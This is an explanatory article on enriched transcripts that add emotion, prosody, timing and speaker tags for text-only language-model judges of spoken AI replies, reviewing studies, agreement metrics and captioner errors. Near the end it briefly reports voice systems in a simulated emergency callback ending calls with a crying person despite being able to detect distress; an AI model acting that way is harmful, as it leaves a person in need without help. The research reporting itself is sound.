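# Enriched Transcripts for Text Judges of Spoken AI Replies: Adding Emotion, Prosody, Timing and Speaker Tags

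## What an enriched transcript is and why it is given to a text judge

A speech-to-speech model, such as ChatGPT's voice mode, takes a spoken request and returns a spoken reply. Older voice assistants chain three parts: speech recognition writes out the user's words, a language model composes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MTalk-Bench* that this chain adds delay and often loses information about how the user spoke. Newer end-to-end models go directly from input speech to output speech and keep more of the emotion.

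Human listeners are the reference for the quality of a spoken reply, but *SageLM* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as too slow and expensive for the rapid, large-scale testing that model development involves. Many developers instead give a language model a rubric and have it return a score with a written rationale, as *StanceBench* (2026) describes for speech. A text judge is a language model in this role that takes only text, so speech recognition must first transcribe the recording. The resulting plain transcript contains the words but not how the speaker said them. An enriched transcript adds text about delivery, timing or the speaker, usually written by a captioner, which is any model that turns audio into a label or a description.

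The judge's verdict is often a preference label, which records that one reply beats another or that the two tie. Developers use such labels to rank finished models and to train new ones. Ge and colleagues assembled 324,774 synthetic examples, each with a pair of spoken replies and preference labels, to train a judge. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used a text judge's scores to train a speech model. Errors do more harm in training than on a leaderboard, where a wrong score misplaces one model, because a systematic error in the training signal teaches the model to repeat whatever scored well.

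### One exchange, written out twice

Suppose a user tells an assistant about a job interview, and a text judge has to choose between two replies. The example is invented.

| | Plain transcript | Enriched transcript |
|---|---|---|
| The user's recording | "They've moved my interview to tomorrow morning." | The same words, plus: *tone anxious, fast, voice unsteady* |
| Reply A | "Good, less waiting. Shall I put together ten practice questions?" | The same words, plus: *tone cheerful, energetic* |
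| Reply B | "That's short notice. What worries you most about it?" | The same words, plus: *tone calm, reassuring* |
| Better reply | A | B |

A is the better reply on the words alone, because it offers something useful and nothing in the plain transcript suggests that the user is worried. The tags show that worry, which makes B the better choice. If they had described the user as delighted, A would still be better. The tags on the replies matter too, since B would not reassure the user if it were spoken in a flat, hurried voice.

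Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from sentences of this kind, such as a remark about a new shopping mall that a speaker can make happily or angrily. They excluded sentences whose words reveal the mood, as well as questions that deserve the same answer in any tone, such as who the president is. This selection makes the test sharp, but it also prevents the benchmark from measuring how often delivery matters in ordinary use.

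Enrichment can also be mostly numbers. A sample record in *Hearing Between the Lines* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026) includes the transcript of one reply, emotion scores (with all the weight on "neutral"), similarity scores for sixteen accents, four audio-quality scores, a mean pitch of 139 Hz and a speaking rate of about 170 words per minute.

### Content, voice quality and paralinguistics

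Chandra and colleagues ask raters to judge content, voice quality and paralinguistics separately. Content is what the words convey and whether they answer the request. Voice quality covers how natural and clean the audio is, including any mispronunciations, pops or echoes. Paralinguistics covers how the speaker says the words (tone, emphasis, pace, emotion) and whether that suits the user and the instruction. *AudioJudge* (2025) uses a similar division, with a separately prompted judge for each part.

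An overall label may not show which of these decided the preference. Chandra and colleagues used two public sets of listener preferences, SpeakBench and S2S-Arena, to compare a plain-transcript judge with an audio judge, a model that takes the recording itself as input. The plain-transcript judge matched the original labels 59.8% of the time on SpeakBench, against 51.4% for the audio judge, and the two were level on S2S-Arena at about 79%. They think the original labels give too much weight to content. A weak audio judge would produce the same pattern, but their re-rating supports their interpretation. In 173 of 314 S2S-Arena pairs, the new labels mark the paralinguistics of both replies as bad, although the original protocol had forced raters to name a winner. Testing whether enrichment helps therefore requires labels that take delivery into account.

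### The case for keeping a text judge

The most obvious reason to give a judge transcripts instead of audio is cost. Chandra and colleagues used GPT-4o, now an old model, to judge SpeakBench, and paid $12.53 with audio, $2.76 with plain transcripts and $4.16 with enriched ones. Audio input accounts for most of the difference, so the saving depends on what providers charge for it.

Language models also tend to reason better over text. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) reports that one model, used as a judge of translations, scored 40.4 on a measure of rank correlation when given text and 32.0 when given speech. The gap was similar after fine-tuning. Translation quality depends largely on content, though, so this result alone is limited evidence about judging tone.

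*STEB* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a study of how well translated speech preserves the emotion of the original. A text judge compared short written descriptions of the two recordings, and its scores had a correlation of 0.515 with human scores (1 would be perfect). A model that was given the recordings reached 0.044, while human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.584. The study is small, with 160 scored pairs across three qualities, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the raters were reasonably consistent.

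An enriched transcript also lets an auditor inspect the evidence a text judge receives. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six audio judges by varying loudness, richness of content and emotional delivery under controlled conditions. The judges consistently favoured louder recordings, and their rationales rarely named the acoustic cue that had changed the verdict. With an enriched transcript, an auditor can find the line about loudness, delete it and run the judge again. The rationale may still be inaccurate, since a text judge can cite one line and depend on another.

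The main objection is that a text judge can use only what the description contains. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) states that judging from text gives no direct access to the acoustic and paralinguistic properties of speech. Ge and colleagues give the example of a user who announces a million-dollar lottery win. A good reply should sound surprised or share the user's joy, but a plain transcript cannot show whether it does, and speech recognition errors make the problem worse. Enrichment only partly solves this, because the judge still misses anything the captioner leaves out, such as an audible hesitation before a reassuring sentence.

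In Du and colleagues' study, judges working from raw audio did poorly on non-verbal cues, and their correlations with human raters fell to near zero. For judges working from transcripts with tags such as "[laughs]", the correlations often exceeded 0.85. But these judges received whatever tags were available, and annotators had written cues into many of the dialogue scripts before recording. The 0.85 figure is therefore better evidence of what a text judge can do with good tags than of what it would do with a captioner's tags.

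### Three places where signal is lost

A cue that listeners notice may not affect the judge's verdict as it should because the transcript format cannot express it, the captioner gets it wrong, or the judge misuses it.

Format loss occurs when the available labels cannot describe what is in the audio. If the captioner must choose among happy, sad, angry and neutral, the anxious user in the example has no correct label. Cheng and colleagues similarly object to comparing emotion labels because a label ignores differences within a category, such as intensity. Yang and colleagues found that adding an emotion label for the reply lowered the text judge's correlation with listeners, while a free-text tone description raised it. They suggest that a voice can be reassuring or apologetic without fitting any emotion category.

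Captioner loss occurs when the format allows the right description but the captioner writes a wrong one. For example, it might mark the anxious user as excited. When Yang and colleagues replaced the true labels for the user's speech with captioners' guesses, agreement with listeners fell, most for emotion and sarcasm. Chandra and colleagues also list errors from their automatic extractors as a limitation of their method, TRACE.

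Judge loss occurs when the description is adequate but the verdict is still wrong. Cheng and colleagues give an example. They had a language model write short summaries from longer captions, without access to the audio, so the captions already held all the information about the recordings that the summaries did. Yet on emotion, a judge that read the full captions correlated with human scores at only 0.047, against 0.515 with the summaries, so it failed to use relevant information in the captions.

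Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, draw related distinctions for audio judges. They keep the user's words fixed, change the tone so that a different reply becomes correct, and then run three tests on each item:

- whether the model can identify the user's emotion from the recording;
- whether it can choose the right reply when the prompt states the emotion in writing;
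- whether it can choose the right reply from the recording alone.

An audio judge's failure to identify the emotion corresponds to captioner loss. When the emotion is given in writing, the judge is in the same position as a text judge with a true label, so failure on that test is judge loss. Nothing corresponds to format loss, because an audio judge doesn't need a written description.

On single-utterance items where Gemini 3 Pro passed both component tests, it still chose the wrong reply 26% of the time when judging from the recording. An enriched transcript should help with such items because it states the emotion in writing. In the same tests, some verdicts were correct even though a component test had failed. Errors can cancel out, so a judge's accuracy alone does not show where information was lost.

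### Measuring agreement with listeners

Pairwise judging sets two replies side by side and asks which is better. Pointwise judging scores one reply at a time. Du and colleagues use both, with votes between two models' replies and a checklist of seven to nine yes-or-no criteria for a single reply. Yang and colleagues score each reply from 1 to 5. (Miller and colleagues use "pointwise" differently, for one recording of the user with two candidate replies.)

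For pairwise labels, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the judge's label matches the human one. Whether an accuracy is good depends on the number of possible labels, since guessing gives 50% when one reply must win but 25% under the scheme of Chandra and colleagues, which adds "both good" and "both bad".

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

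Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random at their own usual frequencies. If two raters agree on 80% of pairs and each picks the first reply half the time, pₑ is 50% and kappa is 0.6. If they still agree on 80% of pairs but each picks the first reply 90% of the time, pₑ is 82% and kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

Pointwise scores call for correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely the judge's scores x and the human scores y follow a straight line:

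r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r calculated on ranks, so only the order counts. If listeners give five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 while the judge gives 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5, Spearman's ρ is a perfect 1 and Pearson's r is about 0.75. Neither measure is affected by a constant offset, so a judge that scores every reply one point lower than listeners do still correlates perfectly with them.

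Human-human agreement is any of these measures computed between people. It is a practical ceiling, since a judge can hardly be expected to match listeners more closely than they match each other. This ceiling is uncertain. Miller and colleagues gave five people single-utterance items whose correct answers followed from how the researchers built them, and individual accuracy ranged from 62% to 100%.

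### The recovered share

The recovered share expresses how far the added descriptions close the gap between a plain transcript and that ceiling:

recovered share = (enriched − plain) / (human-human − plain)

In a hypothetical example, a text judge agrees with listeners on 50% of pairs when given plain transcripts and 62% when given enriched ones, while two listeners agree with each other on 80%. The added descriptions close 12 points of the 30-point gap between the plain-transcript judge and the listeners, a recovered share of 40%. All three agreement rates must use the same measure, labels and items.

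The formula is unreliable when the human reference is noisy, especially when the gap in the denominator is small. If the two listeners had agreed on only 56% of pairs, the same 12-point gain would give a recovered share of 200%. If human-human agreement falls below the plain-transcript score, the recovered share is negative even though the descriptions helped.

This happens on SpeakBench, where Chandra and colleagues report 62.7% accuracy for plain transcripts, 68.6% for enriched ones and 60.0% for human-human agreement, which gives a recovered share of about −219%. The 60.0% comes from a second, independent rating of a random subset. The same paper also reports 74.9% agreement between a first, unguided pass over the items and a later pass that rated each dimension before the overall result. Using that figure as the ceiling would give a recovered share of 48%, but this is no more reliable,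 because agreement between two passes is a looser test than agreement between independent ratings. For data like these, the gain of 5.9 points is more useful than the recovered share.

Yang and colleagues discarded replies on which all three raters disagreed, and Cheng and colleagues also filtered for consistency. Such filtering raises the ceiling and removes contested cases, where differences in delivery may be subtle. A majority vote among several listeners is usually steadier than any one listener's score, so a judge can match the vote more often than two listeners match each other. In that case, a recovered share above 100% does not prove that the judge is better than a human listener.

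## Choosing what to describe and in what form

A designer determines the format loss by deciding what the transcript may contain, before the captioner processes any audio. The options range from a single tag such as "[laughs]" to tables of pitch measurements, and many pipelines combine several.

### Event tags, emotion labels and scores

An inline event tag marks a sound, such as a laugh or a sigh, at the point in the words where it occurs. Language models have probably seen many such tags in scripts and subtitles, so the tags need little explanation. But they don't convey manner. A judge that reads "[laughs]" has to guess from the surrounding words whether the laugh was warm or mocking. Tags also work badly for lasting qualities, such as a tired voice, because these don't belong to any particular word.

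Other inline marks record emphasis and phrasing. *Read to Hear* (2025) uses a language model to assess pronunciation from text. An asterisk follows each word the speaker accents through pitch, and a percent sign marks each phrase boundary. The result for prosody was 0.231 with one version of these marks and 0.353 with another, while fluency barely changed (0.617 and 0.604). The prompt has to define such marks, and the choice of notation seems to affect how well the model reads them.

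An emotion label gives one category for a whole utterance. A language model can interpret "angry" without further explanation, and developers can easily check the label against the correct one. But a single label leaves out intensity, mixed feelings and any change of mood partway through. *Towards Fine-Grained and Multi-Granular Contrastive Language-Speech Pre-training* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) describes fixed tags as an information bottleneck for this reason.

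People also disagree about which label is right. *Beyond Text* (Hu and Choi, 2026) measured how well annotators agreed on the emotion labels in IEMOCAP, a widely used set of dialogues performed by ten actors. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.279, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

A vector of emotion scores, such as happy 0.5, neutral 0.4 and sad 0.1, keeps more information than the top label alone but is harder to interpret. The 0.5 could reflect mild happiness, mixed feelings or uncertainty in the classifier. Such scores usually measure the classifier's confidence, but a judge may read the 0.5 as mild happiness.

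Some researchers replace emotion categories with three scales: valence (how positive the speaker feels), arousal (how activated) and dominance (how much in control). In Hu and Choi's analysis, annotator agreement measured by alpha was 0.680 for valence, 0.304 for arousal and 0.271 for dominance. Valence had a smaller advantage over category labels on Fleiss' kappa, which counts only exact matches (0.316 against 0.273). Annotators seem to give similar valence ratings more often than identical ones.

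### Why tone is not a kind of emotion

An emotion is a state of the speaker, whereas tone, in the sense that judges of spoken replies need, is the speaker's attitude towards the listener or the subject. The usual list of six basic emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise) doesn't include "professional". It also leaves out "reassuring", because whether a voice is reassuring depends on the listener as much as on the speaker. A calm voice may reassure an anxious user and sound dismissive to an angry one, yet an emotion classifier would probably label it "neutral" both times.

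The difference matters most for the assistant's replies. Users do get angry or frightened, but Yang and colleagues note in *ParaS2S* that anger, fear and disgust are often undesirable in a spoken agent. Half of the basic categories are therefore of little use for describing its replies. Their judge's prompt contains labels for the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, but only a transcript and a tone description for the reply. Sarcasm needs its own label because it also involves attitude. In a sarcastic compliment, a displeased speaker uses words that would normally express pleasure.

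Free text can also describe how speech changes over time. Yang, Han and colleagues distinguish global captions, which summarise a whole clip, from fine-grained captions, which record shifts in style, emphasis and non-verbal sounds during it. A fine-grained caption could say that a speaker hesitates at first and then sounds confident.

Omissions in free-text descriptions are ambiguous. If the description of one reply mentions warmth and the other does not, the judge cannot tell whether the second voice lacked warmth or the captioner wrote about something else. Training data can make this worse. For example, Yang, Han and colleagues discarded captions that explicitly declared something absent when they built their caption dataset. A captioner trained on such data would rarely write "no hesitation", although a judge might need that information.

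It helps to ask for the same kind of description for every reply. Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models*, separate six kinds:

- the speaker's habitual style;
- delivery in the situation;
- emotional expression;
- pragmatics, or what the speaker is doing with the words;
- the impression on a listener;
- an overall summary.

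The impression on a listener is probably the most useful of these for comparing two replies to an anxious user. But describing it also means that the captioner makes part of the judgment. Once a description calls a voice "reassuring", the judge has little left to decide about its delivery, and a wrong word affects the score almost directly.

### One reply in four formats

Reply B to the user with the interview was "That's short notice. What worries you most about it?" Suppose the voice says the first sentence briskly, gives a short, kind laugh, and then asks the question more slowly and softly. The figures below are invented.

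| Format | What the judge reads | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Event tag | "That's short notice. [laughs] What worries you most about it?" | The voice laughed at bad news, kindly or otherwise |
| Emotion scores | The words, plus: *happy 0.52, neutral 0.39, sad 0.06, angry 0.03* | The reply sounds cheerful, which may not suit an anxious user |
| Raw figures | The words, plus: *mean pitch 205 Hz, loudness 62 dB, 190 words per minute* | The reply may be hurried; nothing about warmth |
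| Tone description | The words, plus: *brisk, then a gentle laugh; slower, softer and sympathetic on the question* | The delivery suits the user |

The choice of format could change which reply the judge prefers. Reply A, the offer of practice questions, had a cheerful and energetic voice, so an emotion classifier would label both replies as happy. A judge given only the classifier's scores might decide based on the words and choose A. The tone description shows how the two voices differ, and that difference favours B.

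The raw figures are the easiest to verify because anyone with the recording can recalculate them. But an average of 190 words per minute doesn't show that the reply slowed down for its question, which made it sound caring. The tone description captures that change, but a human listener has to check whether "sympathetic" is accurate. Including both in the transcript helps an auditor catch some errors. If the reply is described as "slow throughout" but its average rate is 190 words per minute, either the description or the figure is wrong.

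### Why a bare number needs a reference value

The sample record from TRACE, described earlier, gave a mean pitch of 139 Hz. That is ordinary for a man and low for most women, so without context it is better evidence of who is speaking than of how they are speaking. Yang, Han and colleagues list mean pitch with age, gender and accent as a trait of the speaker, and speaking rate, emotion and volume as traits that vary with the situation. Loudness is also hard to interpret because it depends on the distance to the microphone and the recording level.

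The simplest correction expresses a measurement x relative to the same speaker's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

If reply B's voice averages 160 words per minute with a standard deviation of 15, a rate of 190 has a z-score of 2, which is fast for that voice. If the voice averages 188, a rate of 190 is ordinary.

*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) provides some evidence that comparison makes acoustic values usable. It used recordings of people reading neutral sentences aloud, many with a hand in ice-cold water. Seven audio models recognised pain from the voice at about chance, even when given two clips of one speaker reading the same sentence. Adding the pain-related acoustic cues to the prompt as text raised accuracy at choosing between the two clips by up to 32 points. Each clip served as a reference for the other. A text judge comparing replies from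 two speech models lacks such a reference because the voices differ.

Developers compare speech measurements with different reference values. *Finding Emotions Where They Belong* (2026) gives ChatGPT the speaker's low, mean and high values along with measurements from five parts of the clip, and asks for one sentence of 15 to 30 words. The sentence must not name the emotion, but the prompt includes the emotion label, so ChatGPT may favour cues that fit it. *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* (2026) compares pitch with both the speaker's median and the median for the speaker's gender, and labels it "low" or "high" if either comparison supports that label. A woman with a naturally deep voice can therefore be labelled "low" when she is speaking in her usual way.

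Comparing speech only with the speaker's own average can also hide a fault that listeners notice, as when a speech model always talks too fast and the transcript reads "normal rate for this speaker". For replies, it is safer to give comparisons with both the voice's own average and the norm for the language, as in "190 words per minute, normal for this voice, fast for English". A user's mood shows in the comparison with their own average, but that requires earlier recordings, which a first-time user does not have.

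### Putting vocal features into words

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Silent Letters*, described vocal features to language models in ordinary words. They measured speaking rate and the average and variation of both volume and pitch, then replaced each figure with a category from "very low" to "very high". In the five-category version, "medium" covered the middle half of the values and each extreme category covered a tenth. They set the thresholds from the speaker's own recordings when there were enough.

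In the paper's example, a speaker mentions that a friend is moving out of an amazing place, the listener asks "Really?", and the speaker answers "yeah". The model labels the speaker excited when given only the words, but neutral when also given a description of the voice as quiet, slow and low-pitched.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether converting figures to categories loses information. Small conventional classifiers given only the vocal features scored an average F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.320 with the figures and 0.313 with five categories, so little was lost. The researchers did not give a language model the raw figures, so the result supports categories as a compact format but does not show that language models perform better with words than with numbers.

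A second version added interpretations, called "impressions", such as that a loud voice might indicate excitement, confidence or urgency. Without special training for the task, two small models did slightly better with impressions than with plain descriptions. After fine-tuning (further training on task examples), the advantage mostly disappeared. A fixed interpretation can also mislead, since a loud voice may be angry.

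*OmniVox* (2025) prompted a model that accepts audio to write its own acoustic descriptions, then compared them with categories calculated by Wu and colleagues' method. On IEMOCAP, the match was fair for average volume (an F1 of 0.68) and poor for pitch variation (0.27), which favours direct measurement of cues that signal processing can calculate. In *BatonVoice* (2025), a language model plans synthetic speech by writing numerical values, rather than categories, for the pitch, energy and other features of each stretch of about a second. A judge's input could use the same format, though writing plausible values is a different task from interpreting them.

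*VowelPrompt* (Wang, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes individual vowels instead of whole utterances. The method finds each vowel in the recording, measures its pitch, loudness and length, adjusts for the speaker and vowel type, and writes the results as words. Five categories per feature worked best. Without fine-tuning, the score on IEMOCAP was 57.5 with two categories, 60.7 with five and 59.2 with eight.

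The table compares whole-utterance descriptions with plain transcripts across three studies. Scores are weighted F1 out of 100 for naming the speaker's emotion. The models' input also included earlier turns of the conversation. MELD consists of clips from the television series *Friends*.

| Study | Model | Recordings | Plain | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B | IEMOCAP | 35.1 | 44.2 |
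| Wu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | IEMOCAP | 59.0 | 59.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned | MELD | 67.4 | 67.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | IEMOCAP | 53.6 | 58.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | MELD | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Hu and Choi | LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | IEMOCAP | 68.2 | 71.8 |
| Hu and Choi | LLaMA-3.3-70B, fine-tuned | IEMOCAP | 72.1 | 72.1 |

Hu and Choi suggest that large models can infer part of the delivery from the language, which would explain why two of the stronger models gained nothing. But GPT-4o is also a strong model and did gain on IEMOCAP, so model strength can't be the whole explanation. Recording quality also matters. MELD has background laughter and overlapping speakers, which make the measurements less reliable. On that dataset, whole-utterance descriptions lowered GPT-4o's score by almost six points, while vowel-level descriptions raised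 the score slightly, to 64.2.

These tests probably understate how much descriptions can help a judge when the words are neutral, because in ordinary dialogue the words often reveal the emotion. They also leave out one of the judge's tasks, deciding whether the reply's delivery suits the user.

A language model can rely heavily on descriptions, at least after training on them. When Wang and colleagues attached vowel descriptions from sad speech to happy utterances without changing the words, the share that their model labelled sad rose from 18.7% to 45.8%. A captioner's error could change a judge's verdict in the same way.

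More detail is not always better. At about 150 words per minute, a 30-second reply contains about 75 words and roughly 100 vowels, so six descriptors per vowel would add about 600 descriptors to a 75-word transcript. Even with whole-utterance descriptions, Wu and colleagues got a better result from adding only pitch to the last three turns of context (72.6) than from adding every feature (71.5).

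Pitch, loudness and rate also miss part of what a voice conveys. Hu and Choi's best model overall reached 0.465 on arousal, measured by a correlation that also penalises constant offsets. An earlier network trained on audio and text reached 0.736 on the same corpus, although the two studies may have divided the data differently. Hu and Choi connect their low score to disagreement between annotators, and they list the loss of acoustic detail as a limitation. The lost detail is the likelier reason for the gap, because the earlier network faced the same disagreement.

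### Describing the speaker

The right answer sometimes depends on the speaker's age, gender or accent. In an example from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, a user asks for instructions on buying stock. An adult should get the steps for opening a brokerage account, while a child should first hear that a parent or guardian may need to open a custodial account. The request has the same words in both cases, so a judge with a plain transcript has no reason to prefer the second reply for the child.

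A wrong age label also does harm. If the captioner mistakes an adult with a high voice for a child, the judge will reward a patronising reply. An uncertain label ("possibly a child") gives the judge a reason to credit a reply that asks the user's age, which would suit either case. The categories must also match the rubric. Yang and colleagues' guideline penalises slang addressed to an elderly user, but they label age only as "adult" or "child", so the judge cannot tell when that rule applies.

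Gender labels are harder to defend. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for help choosing workout clothes. The model reply for a male voice suggests tank tops, T-shirts and shorts, and the one for a female voice suggests sports bras, leggings and lightweight tops. The guideline gives 1 point out of 5 for a male-specific recommendation to a female user, or the reverse. Many women train in T-shirts and shorts, so the rule encourages the judge to reward a guess about what women wear, when the user asked only for gym clothes.

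The best case for labelling a voice as male or female is sex-specific advice, such as advice on cancer screening, though the right advice depends on the user's anatomy, which a voice indicates only loosely. Yang and colleagues give a male voice asking for cervical cancer screening as an example of an unreasonable test item, but a trans man may need that screening. The assistant can ask about anatomy or cover both possibilities.

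Agreement with human scores is not conclusive either, because the experts who scored the replies in the paper's main comparison belonged to the group that designed the guideline. A high correlation therefore partly shows that the judge follows the same guideline as the experts.

Accent matters when the user has asked for one, and Chandra and colleagues include "simple accent proxies" among TRACE's features. In other cases, an accent label mostly lets the judge mark a voice down for its accent. The label may also be wrong, because a classifier with sixteen accents will assign the closest one to a speaker who has none of them.

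Captioners that write free text can invent an accent. Chandra, Sharma and colleagues checked captions from nine general audio-language models for unsupported claims about accent, speaker identity, emotion and acoustics. The share of captions with severe inventions ranged from 7.6% to 63.8% across the models, but the researchers do not report accent errors separately. The model with the lowest share scored only 3.62 out of 10 for matching the known attributes, so its captions may have had few inventions because they gave little detail.

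Speaker descriptors also raise a privacy problem that tone descriptions mostly avoid. A recording already contains clues to age, gender and origin, but a line such as "woman, about 60, Nigerian accent" makes them searchable for anyone who can read the logs. If another company hosts the text judge, that company receives the line too, and the user may never see it or be able to correct it. The problem mainly concerns recordings of real users, since synthetic test voices pose little risk. For real users, a developer can leave speaker descriptors out by default, add age only where a safety rule depends on it, and delete the label after scoring.

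## Producing the descriptions and the errors captioners make

Most pipelines need several tools to fill in the chosen format from a recording. Yang and colleagues use separate classifiers to label the user's speech, and an audio language model, which writes text about a recording, to describe the tone of the reply. Other pipelines calculate pitch and loudness directly from the signal.

### Measuring pitch and loudness

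The software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, often about 25 milliseconds long, and calculates a value for each. For loudness, it takes the root mean square of the N samples x in the frame and compares it with a reference level x₀, in decibels:

level = 20 log₁₀ [ √(Σxᵢ² / N) / x₀ ]

A common method for pitch is autocorrelation, which compares the frame with a copy of itself shifted by k samples:

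r(k) = Σ xᵢ xᵢ₊ₖ

A vowel's waveform nearly repeats each time the vocal folds open and close, so r(k) peaks when the shift k equals one cycle. At 16,000 samples per second, a peak at k = 80 means a pitch of 16,000 / 80 = 200 Hz.

Pitch-tracking software sometimes reports half the true pitch. At 16,000 samples per second, a 200 Hz wave repeats every 80 samples, but it also repeats every 160, so the software can mistake the longer interval for the cycle and report 100 Hz. A few such frames can make a steady voice look highly variable, and a program that converts the measurements to words might then label it "expressive". Sounds such as "s" and "f" have no repeating cycle, so the software has to leave them out of the average pitch. Background noise raises the measured sound level.

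### Emotion, age and gender classifiers

Labelled emotional speech is scarce, so modern classifiers usually learn in two stages. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *emotion2vec*, first trained a network on 262 hours of emotional speech without using any labels. They trained two copies of the network together, a "teacher" and a "student":

1. Convolutional layers turn the waveform into 50 vectors per second.
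2. The training program hides random stretches of these vectors from the student, while the teacher gets all of them.
3. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output for the hidden stretches, and also the teacher's average output for the whole clip.
4. After each update, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

The student minimises the sum of two errors, one for the hidden frames and one for the whole utterance:

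L = L_frame + α L_utterance

Ma and colleagues set α to 1. They include the second term because emotion can affect a whole clip as well as a single moment.

This stage involves no emotion labels. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the network and train a small classifier on labelled clips. The classifier returns a score for each category the annotators used, and only those. For the IEMOCAP recordings, Ma and colleagues merged "excited" into "happy" to get four classes of more even size.

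The classifier was trained on 262 hours of English speech by actors, YouTube speakers and podcast guests. The replies a text judge scores come from speech models, so the classifier has to work on a kind of voice it wasn't trained on.

Similarly, Yang and colleagues used an age classifier built on wav2vec 2.0, a general-purpose speech network, and a gender classifier built on ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker-recognition design that condenses a clip into one vector.

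The accuracy of such tools depends heavily on the categories. Yang, Han and colleagues tested CLSP, a network that maps recordings and written descriptions into the same vector space and picks the description closest to the recording. Without training on the categories, it correctly labelled every clip from 24 actors as male or female. Its accuracy was 40.6% on four age groups, and on emotion it ranged from 35.1% with six categories to 57.2% with four. A transcript that distinguishes only adults from children is therefore probably safer than one that calls a speaker middle-aged.

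### Audio language models that write captions

An audio language model usually has three parts. An encoder turns the recording into vectors, an adapter converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the caption one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the audio, the prompt and the caption so far, so once the model has written "a warm and", it will produce a plausible next adjective even if the recording doesn't support it.

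Many caption datasets are made by having classifiers assign tags and a text model rewrite the tags as sentences. Wrong tags carry over into the sentences, and the rewriting can add new mistakes. Yang, Han and colleagues instead had an audio language model write captions directly from the recording. For 1,000 clips, they gave Gemini 3 Pro the recording and a caption from each method, and it usually rated the direct caption higher for correctness, coverage and naturalness. But Gemini also processes audio with a language model, so it may miss some of the same things the captioner misses.

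The same researchers used a text model to filter the direct captions. The model received each caption with the transcript and any human tags, and rejected captions that, for example, described background noise. Such a filter can't detect when a caption wrongly describes a flat voice as warm unless a human tag contradicts the caption.

### Guessing the mood from the words

A captioner that receives speech also receives the words, which often suggest a mood. For "They've moved my interview to tomorrow morning", it could write "anxious" because most people would be. That guess fits the anxious user in the running example but would be wrong for a delighted one. Developers can easily overlook this error because the words and the voice usually agree in ordinary speech.

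A captioner that infers mood from the words also defeats the purpose of enrichment. The text judge already has the words, so it receives the same evidence twice, the second time presented as a fact about the voice.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of words from that of voice by sorting recordings into four conditions. In the first, actors read neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with varied emotions. In the second, words and voice express the same emotion. In the third, which uses sarcastic television clips, words and voice conflict. The fourth contains laughs, sighs and other sounds without words. Models chose from a list of five to ten emotions. The table gives the accuracy of the five audio-capable models when they received only the recording.

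| Condition | Lowest | Highest | Always choosing the commonest emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 16.5% | 34.9% | 16.9% |
| Words and voice agree | 30.7% | 42.4% | 26.5% |
| Words and voice conflict | 35.8% | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| No words | 15.7% | 22.7% | 32.6% |

On the neutral sentences, models tended to answer "neutral" regardless of how the voice sounded. Supplying a transcript with the recording made this worse for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 41.7%. Developers should test a captioner with and without the transcript before deciding to include the transcript in the prompt.

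Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on the words than on how they are spoken. But the models also favoured "neutral" on the wordless clips, where no words could mislead them, so weak perception of the voice must be part of the problem.

Those models date from 2025, and some newer ones recognise strong emotion much better. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, synthesised the same words in two deliveries, such as calm and crying, and asked four commercial voice systems whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus answered yes in all 20 runs on each distressed, frightened or sarcastic clip and in none on the controls. GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live were also reliable on the distressed, frightened and sarcastic clips. A text model given only the words answered yes in 0, 0 and 5 of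 20 runs, so the wording revealed little about the delivery.

The fourth system, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, called the calm speaker distressed in 15 of 20 runs. It also flagged the sincere clip as sarcastic 20 times, but the sarcastic clip only 4 times.

In the same study's simulated emergency callback, all four systems ended the call with a crying person who insisted that nothing was wrong, although three of them could detect the distress when asked. This is a reason to separate the captioner from the judge, since a model that can detect distress but doesn't act on it may be a useful captioner even if it would be a poor judge.

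Prompting alone is unlikely to stop a captioner from relying on the words. Bartelds and colleagues cite a test in which four spoken language models followed the words when predicting emotion, even when prompted to use only the voice. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (2026) reports a strong tendency to follow the words across 2,000 clips and ten tasks.

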